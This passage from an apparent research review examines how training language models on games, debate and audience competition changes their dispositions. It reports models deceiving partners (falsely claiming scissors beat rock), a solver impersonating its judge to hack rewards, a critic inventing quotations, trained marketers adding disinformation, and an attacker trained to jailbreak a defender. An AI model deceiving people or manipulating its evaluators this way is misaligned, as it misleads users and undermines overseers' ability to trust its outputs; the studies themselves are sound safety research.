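The same change in behaviour counts as progress in the prisoner's dilemma and as interference in Harmony. In the stag hunt, the measure would also count always hunting stag as an error, even though a pair that did so would earn 4 points each, compared with an average of 2.67 each for a pair that followed the mixed equilibrium.

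In the experiment, Chicken, Pure Coordination and the Entry Game (two firms decide whether to enter a market) were the best games to train on, judged by the average improvement in other games. Harmony, a trust game and a price war between two firms were the worst, so the two zero-sum games fell in between. The pair of games explained 77.1 per cent of the variation in transfer scores, while the model explained 2.8 per cent.

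Caiata and colleagues could partly predict the scores from two numbers for each game. The first measures how evenly the equilibrium mixes the available actions, and the second measures how much the best action depends on what the other player does. Both range from 0 to 1, and both are 1 for rock-paper-scissors and for Pure Coordination, in which two players get the same reward and do better if they choose the same action. A model can therefore learn to mix its actions evenly from either a strictly competitive game or a common-payoff game.

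The two numbers don't distinguish Harmony from the prisoner's dilemma. Both are 0 for each game because each has one action that is always best, but that action is to cooperate in Harmony and to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Training on the prisoner's dilemma transferred strongly to two other games where defecting is always best, but there was no meaningful transfer between any of these three games and Harmony.

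Researchers could also use Harmony to test for spite. Suppose both players get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 2. Defecting always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and its partner's by 2, so only an agent with λ below −0.5 would do it deliberately. But a model that had learned from rock-paper-scissors to mix its actions would also defect half the time, so researchers would need to check that the model defects more often than chance and responds to changes in the payoffs.

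### Skill at zero-sum games

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model only on zero-sum games. They used random payoff tables in which each player had two or three actions, and tested the model on larger tables. The model had to propose a strategy for each player. An answer counted as a success if neither player could gain much by changing strategy.

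In games with five actions per player, the original model succeeded 2 per cent of the time, counting the best of four attempts at each game. After training on solved examples, it succeeded in 61 per cent. Training without solutions, using a reward for getting close to equilibrium, raised the figure to 37 per cent on average, but separate runs ranged from 14 to 58 per cent.

This is clear evidence that skill can carry over to harder zero-sum games. It is little evidence about dispositions, because the model chose both players' strategies and was not rewarded for making either side win. The model was also given only one player's payoffs, since the other player's were always the negatives of those. Nie and colleagues did not test it on general-sum games. In a general-sum game, a model that had learned to assume the other player's payoffs were the negatives of its own would play maximin whenever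 it was given only its own payoffs. Researchers could check for this by giving the model both players' payoffs and asking what the other player would gain from each action.

### Self-interest in repeated games

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, copies of a model played general-sum games against each other, and reinforcement learning rewarded each copy for its own payoff. All the models tested became greedy.

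In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1 point. They each send one message and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to its request.

The players earn the most together, 100 points, if the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. The winning hand changes between rounds, so each player would average 50. The trained models told each other the truth about their hands but then both asked for all ten coins. Each got five, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

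The player with the losing hand gains 5 points by asking for ten coins, and the other player loses 50. An agent with λ above 0.1 would not do this in a single round, but a selfish agent (λ = 0) or a spiteful one would. Each model was rewarded for its own points, so selfishness is enough to explain the behaviour.

Training against a more cooperative opponent also produced deception. A small model learned to exploit a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. After the hands were known, the small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model went along with this.

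### Advantage Alignment

The researchers countered the greed with a method called Advantage Alignment. Let A₁ be the agent's advantage (as in SPIRAL, how much better it did than average) and A₂ its partner's. Where ordinary reinforcement learning uses only A₁, Advantage Alignment uses

A₁ + w·A₂.

The weight w is a constant times the sum of the agent's own earlier values of A₁ in that game, with recent rounds counting more. It is positive after good results and negative after bad ones.

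Suppose the agent loses 2 points by sharing and its partner gains 10. If w is 0.5, the total is −2 + 5 = 3, so training encourages sharing. If w is −0.5, the total is −2 − 5 = −7, so training discourages it. With the same negative weight, training would encourage an action that takes 1 point from the agent and 6 from its partner, because −1 + 3 = 2.

During training, w therefore acts like a social weight that depends on past results. Agents learn to cooperate with those who cooperate and to punish those who don't. The formula doesn't account for whether the partner caused the bad results, so an agent could in principle learn to punish a partner for its own mistakes. Comparing games that had the same random events reduced the role of luck.

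The table shows the average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperative agents had trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

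The Advantage Alignment agents did much better together than greedy agents did, and greedy partners gained little from playing with them. But the Advantage Alignment agents took some advantage of partners that always cooperated. New agents trained for their own reward against fixed Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate.

With this method, two of eight runs still ended in greed. The agents played only the games they had trained on, so the experiments don't show whether greed or reciprocity carries over to a different game.

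### Cooperation from varied opponents

Self-interested training can produce cooperation even without an extra term in the learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, which predict what comes next in a game, to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random, without being told which opponent it faced. Each maximized only its own payoff, but the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

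Weis and colleagues traced this to a process that begins when agents face varied opponents, which makes it worthwhile to work out each opponent's strategy and adapt to it during a game. An agent that adapts can be extorted, because an opponent can reward it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking a larger share. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and training reinforces the change.

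The agents learned to defect if they played only against another learning agent. They also learned to defect if they knew in advance what kind of opponent they faced, because they no longer had to learn to adapt. The same payoffs can therefore lead to mutual defection or cooperation, depending on the training partners. These agents were not language models, and the experiment did not test them in other games.

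### From the Red-Black Game to Sugarscape

Cooperative behaviour can carry over too. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the Red-Black Game, a version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Team members discuss each round and then vote on whether to cooperate (black) or defect (red). Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the ten rounds count for more.

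Hsing and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to imitate a larger model, Kimi-K2, rather than training it on payoffs. Kimi-K2 played the game and wrote arguments for cooperating. The researchers kept only the examples in which it chose to cooperate and justified this by the common good, and removed any that argued for retaliation.

Putting one trained agent in a team with four untrained ones raised the cooperation rate from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent in scenarios not used in training. When trained agents could state their vote but not argue for it, the rate was only 38 per cent. So the model had learned, among other things, how to persuade others.

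The researchers then tested the model in Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents on a grid need both sugar and spice to survive. Each agent uses up one faster than the other, so trading can help both sides, but an agent can break its promise after agreeing to a trade. The researchers compared a group made up only of trained agents with one made up only of untrained agents, and gave both the same prompt, which told them to act as exploiters.

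| Result | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Agents that avoided starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |

This is a large change in a game with different rules, and it happened despite instructions to be selfish. But selfish agents also benefit from trade, so the result does not show that the trained agents valued each other's survival. They had all learned from the same demonstrations, which may have made it easy for them to agree. Testing them alongside agents that break promises would show whether they could protect themselves.

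The agents also rated their own moral outlook on a scale from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism). Both groups started at −0.8. The trained agents' ratings rose by 0.046 on average and the untrained agents' by 0.002, so the trained agents still described themselves as highly self-interested while trading successfully.

### What moved

The table sorts the main experiments by what changed. Only Caiata and colleagues and Nie and colleagues used any zero-sum games.

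| Experiment | What the model learned from | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Caiata and colleagues | Equilibrium choices in one of 15 games | Strategy |
| Nie and colleagues | Solved zero-sum games, or a reward for finding solutions | Strategy |
| Jiao and colleagues | Its own payoff against a cooperator | Selfishness |
| *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* | Its own payoff against copies of itself | Selfishness, within the training game |
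| Lu and colleagues | Choices of a selfish or a moral player | Selfishness or moral concern, depending on the examples |
| Hsing and colleagues | Cooperative arguments and votes | Cooperation and persuasion |

None of these experiments found clear evidence of spite, but few could have detected it, because a selfish agent and a mildly spiteful one would usually have acted alike except in the SVO choices and Harmony. The most direct test for spite would be to train one copy of a model on Matching Pennies for real payoffs and another on the prisoner's dilemma, then compare their SVO angles.

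### Other explanations

The wording of the prompt could account for some of the apparent changes in disposition. A model trained to maximize points may learn to act selfishly whenever a prompt offers it points, yet it might be as helpful as before when a person asks it for advice. SVO and the Dictator Game can't rule this out because they also involve choices about points or money. Researchers could test this by hiding the same trade-off in an ordinary task, such as deciding how much of a shared computing budget to leave for another user.

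Prompts alone can also change behaviour. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* assigned models a social value orientation (SVO) angle in the prompt. Models given selfish angles asked for more than they offered in trades far more often than models given prosocial ones. Comparisons of a model before and after training therefore need identical prompts, preferably in several wordings, because a trained model may react differently to the same wording.

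Small models' choices may reflect confusion more than disposition. All the models in the 15-game grid had at most 3 billion parameters, and a model that misreads a payoff table can look generous or hostile by accident. Larger models also have trouble producing valid answers. When Nie and colleagues trained their model on somewhat larger tables, it became better at choosing strategies for seven actions, but its share of valid answers for twelve actions fell from 99 per cent to zero.

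Researchers also need to know how the model would have changed without training on the game. In *COOPSHIFT* (2026), Liu, Du and colleagues compared seven families of language models at three stages: after pretraining, after learning from demonstrations, and after further training on preferences or rewards. The developers had trained these models for purposes such as following instructions or solving maths problems, not to win the games in the study. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and forty past rounds visible, the average cooperation rate was 54 per cent after pretraining, 16 per cent after demonstrations, and 12 per cent after the final stage.

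Across six games, showing models forty past rounds instead of two also reduced cooperation, by about 1 percentage point after pretraining, 8 points after training on demonstrations and 11 points after the final stage. A one-off test would miss this effect. Lu and colleagues also found that o3-mini and o4-mini, two reasoning models they had not fine-tuned, almost never cooperated in games where GPT-4o nearly always did.

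Relative standing may also affect some models' choices before any game training. *neuralFOMO* (2025) let language models choose between point allocations, showed them what a peer had supposedly chosen, and let them change their answer. Several models showed envy-like behaviour that varied with the context and the opponent. A model that prefers to stay ahead of others after zero-sum training might therefore have had that preference before the training.

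## Debate and competition before a judge

In debate training, two copies of an AI system argue against each other before a judge. The method's inventors hoped it would make AI systems more truthful. But each copy gains only what the other loses, so debate might also teach a model bad habits towards rivals. Macé and colleagues exempted debate from their proposal to replace zero-sum training games. The main experiments show that training to win changes how models argue, but none measured how a debate-trained model treats other agents.

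### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. The simplest version has four steps.

1. Two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
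4. Training adjusts each agent to increase its probability of winning.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand, because each agent has a reason to point out what the other left out. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty should be the best strategy, and people can use a trained agent's first answer without running a debate.

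Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge that saw only those pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. The players used a search program and did not learn, so the experiment did not test how debate affects the players.

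The three researchers admitted that training an AI system to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both agents when both are honest, but nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance, and the agents could collude by telling consistent lies. A zero-sum reward removes the incentive to collude, as long as each agent cares who wins.

### Debate without training

Many papers use the word "debate" for a different technique, in which several models discuss a question and then vote on the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) draw this distinction in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Discussions used only to answer questions do not change the models' weights, so they cannot leave a lasting disposition.

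These discussions can also go wrong without any hostility. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes agents that switched from correct to incorrect answers after reading what other agents had written. A prompt that offered the agents a payoff for being correct did not appear to reduce these switches.

Competitive prompts can make models sound hostile. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), researchers warned agents that the loser would receive no benefits and would be removed from the platform. The agents then boasted more and used more inflammatory language than in an ordinary discussion, though less so when a fair judge was present. This change required no additional training, so an aggressive tone in a trained debater may come from the prompt rather than the training.

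Elasky and colleagues also tested debates before a judge without training any of the models. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, the judge labelled answers more accurately with the critic than with the proposer alone. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic made no difference, and the judge tended to treat its disagreement as evidence in itself and check its claims less. A judge that doesn't check claims is a poor source of training rewards, because a critic can win by sounding confident.

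### What training to win did to debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training language models to debate could make a judge more accurate. The models debated questions about short stories that they could read, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. Each speech earned a reward equal to the judge's expected final confidence in that debater's side.

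For comparison, they trained "consultants", which argued for an assigned answer with no opponent. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants had no clear effect. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories, while consultants quoted 70 per cent fewer, though this drop was barely statistically significant.

The debaters' arguments also worked on a judge they had not trained with. Across stages of training, the debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, who had no opponent. Having an opponent therefore seems to have encouraged debaters to use evidence rather than tricks that worked on only one judge.

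Attacking the opponent's arguments made surprisingly little difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time after reading debates and 75 per cent after reading arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. The debaters may have learned mainly to make a better case for their own side. Arnesen and colleagues tested them only in debates about stories, so the results don't show how they would behave elsewhere.

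In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning on harder problems. They trained one model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both a solver, which answered a competition maths problem, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

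A solver trained alone with the same judge soon learned to manipulate it. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the solver's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without a critic and at 74.7 per cent with one, and it declined much less after the peak when there was a critic. Training on the true answers produced 77.3 per cent accuracy.

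The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. Training produced the same fault-finding critic whether the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws or to present the strongest case against the solver. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question.

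Irving and colleagues noted that no one has to lie in their game, since both agents can defend the same answer. But this critic earns more whenever the judge rejects a solution, so if the solution is correct, the critic can gain only by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues tried using known answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but that critic learned slowly.

They also had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, because without a limit the critic wrote at length and won on almost every problem. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls preventing such exploitation an open challenge and tests panels of several judges as a remedy.

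Kenton and colleagues measured only maths solutions and the judge's verdicts on them. They leave the effects on deception and scheming to future work.

### From a zero-sum reward to spite

For debate to make a model spiteful towards other agents, four claims would have to be true:

1. The debaters' reward is zero-sum.
2. This reward leaves the social weight λ open.
3. Training pushes λ below zero.
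4. The change appears when the model is not debating.

The evidence that the reward is zero-sum is strong. In both trained-debate experiments, the two sides' shares of the judge's support add up to 1, which makes the game constant-sum. The best objection is that Kenton and colleagues also deducted points from a player that wrote too much or used the wrong format. The other player doesn't gain those points, so the total can vary.

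The length penalty should work against strong spite. Suppose a longer critique would shift 0.1 of the judge's support from the solver to the critic but incur a penalty of 0.15. The critic's payoff falls by 0.05 and the solver's falls by 0.1, so the critic prefers the longer version only if λ is below −0.5, and a critic that spiteful would earn less than a selfish one.

Apart from such penalties, the reward is consistent with any λ below 1, as in any two-player constant-sum game. However, λ may be a poor description of what a debater learns. To win, a debater has to predict what the judge will believe, but it doesn't have to represent its opponent's payoff at all. A model that has learned only to persuade the judge gives its opponent's payoff zero weight (λ = 0).

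The opponent is also a copy of the model, so the model might learn to be hostile only towards copies of itself. The agents that sabotaged Hanabi games instead helped copies of themselves and harmed strangers. Either pattern is possible in principle, and neither shows how a debater would treat a person.

There is no direct evidence that debate pushes λ below zero. A selfish critic would also invent quotations, even though they look hostile, because they raise its own reward. The same is true of the solver's rebuttals, which became accusatory when the judge was weak. In the toy model of gradient descent, spite arose only in a network that tracks its rival's payoff, and a debater may not track its opponent's.

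The best objection is that debaters can act only through argument, so they can hurt an opponent only by winning support from the judge, which also benefits them. Unless a penalty outweighs the support they gain, they never practise sacrificing something of their own to harm another agent. Spite is also very hard to detect in transcripts, because hurting the opponent looks the same as trying to win.

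An experimenter could add such a choice to a test debate. After the verdict, each debater could give up 0.05 reward to reduce its opponent's reward by 0.2. Only a debater with λ below −0.25 should accept. The experimenter would also have to give the untrained model the same choice for comparison.

The main reason for concern about behaviour outside the debate is that the solver and critic share weights. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they intend to keep only the solver's first answer when people use the model. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, and consider the method to be working correctly even if the critic lies. But discarding the critic's messages doesn't remove what the shared weights learned from writing them. Training the two roles with separate weights would avoid this, but would take twice the memory.

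Some evidence suggests that habits learned in one role do not carry over to the other. While the critic was bluffing the weak judge, the solver, which shared its weights, did not show the manipulative habits of the solver trained alone. However, training kept correcting the solver's answers, so any habit that lowered its reward would have tended to disappear. That training would not correct the model's behaviour in other settings, such as a negotiation.

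Kenton and colleagues also showed that rewards undid a harmful instruction only when following it made the player lose. They told the solver to give wrong answers, and training taught it to ignore this and solve the problems. But when they told the critic to lead the weak judge to the wrong verdict, it kept inventing errors throughout training.

Researchers should also compare debate with the training it would replace. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to use debate mainly because a model rewarded for cheating may come to misbehave more generally, as happened in Anthropic's coding experiment. If so, debate could improve a model's dispositions overall by reducing cheating, even if it made the model somewhat more hostile to rivals. Researchers could test this by giving the Social Value Orientation choices to the original model, a debate-trained copy and a copy trained without an opponent but with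 the same judge.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience rather than a judge who decides what is true. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different personalities, each of whom chose the message they preferred.

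The researchers then trained the model to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 1,024 training items and another 1,024 test items for each task.

After training with text feedback, the models won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their untrained versions. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm, and human evaluators validated its checks. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

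| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

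Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. Only Llama's disinformation on social media fell. In one sales pitch, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

Some of the headline figures make the trade-off look more consistent than it was. The abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second for Qwen. The largest increase in disinformation, 188.6 per cent, is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. Qwen barely improved at sales, winning 50.5 per cent of contests, yet it misrepresented products more often.

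These results are evidence of indifference to the audience, not of spite towards a rival. A false claim about a watch case may win a sale, though it harms the customer. The models wrote each message without seeing the competing one, so they could not attack it or give up votes to hurt its author. El and Zou measured harm only in the three tasks they used for training, so we don't know whether the models became less honest in other work.

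Competition may not have caused the falsehoods in *Moloch's Bargain*. The experiment had no version in which a model learned from ratings of single messages, without a rival. The DeepMind solver trained alone also learned to manipulate its judge, so seeking approval can be enough to cause this behavior. A rival can help prevent it if the rival can reply, as in debate, but the competing models in *Moloch's Bargain* could not expose each other's falsehoods.

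### Changing the contest

Researchers have proposed other contests, mostly to fix problems with accuracy and training. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) replaces the symmetrical argument with one in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones and an estimator judges how likely each is to be true. This is meant to counter obfuscated arguments, which are so complicated that an honest opponent can't find the flaw in them.

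For example, the prover might claim that a change to a program is correct and support this with tests. The estimator may give a low probability that any single test is enough, but the tests together should still make the claim likely. The prover's argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much.

The paper proves two guarantees. An honest prover that can find a stable argument made of solvable parts can always win against a dishonest estimator. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as its opponent. If an honest prover can't find a stable argument, the method rejects the claim to be safe. These guarantees are about which side wins, so they do not determine how much either side cares about the other's payoff.

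Debate may be harder to get right in practice than in theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models to play this game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but report that the incentives were still misaligned.

Paulus and colleagues abandoned zero-sum rewards in their contest between an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites a request, keeping its meaning, to trick the defender into responding badly. The defender should help with harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards safe information. With zero-sum rewards, the attacker could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good refusal. The researchers argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy and leaves the defender poorly prepared for real attacks. PAIRED's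 designers had the same problem with adversaries that built impossible mazes.

They therefore reward the attacker only for getting the defender to comply with a harmful request or deflect a harmless one. This can also penalize spite. Suppose the defender earns 1 for handling a harmful request well and 0 otherwise, and the attacker earns 1 only if the defender complies. A clever attack works one time in five, while another attack always makes the defender produce gibberish. If the attacker gives weight λ to the defender's reward, the clever attack is worth 0.2 + 0.8λ to it and the gibberish attack is worth 0. An attacker with λ below −0.25 would choose gibberish and lose reward, so training would tend to remove spite that strong. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, gibberish would be the better choice for every λ below 1.

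Paulus and colleagues also give the attacker and defender separate weights, unlike the solver and critic in the DeepMind experiment. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that sharing weights can mix up the two goals, so that an attacker might even learn to refuse to attack. Their defender became both more helpful and harder to trick. The attacker's skill carried over to models outside its training, which made it a strong tool for testing them. This is not evidence of a hostile disposition, because attacking was still its assigned task.
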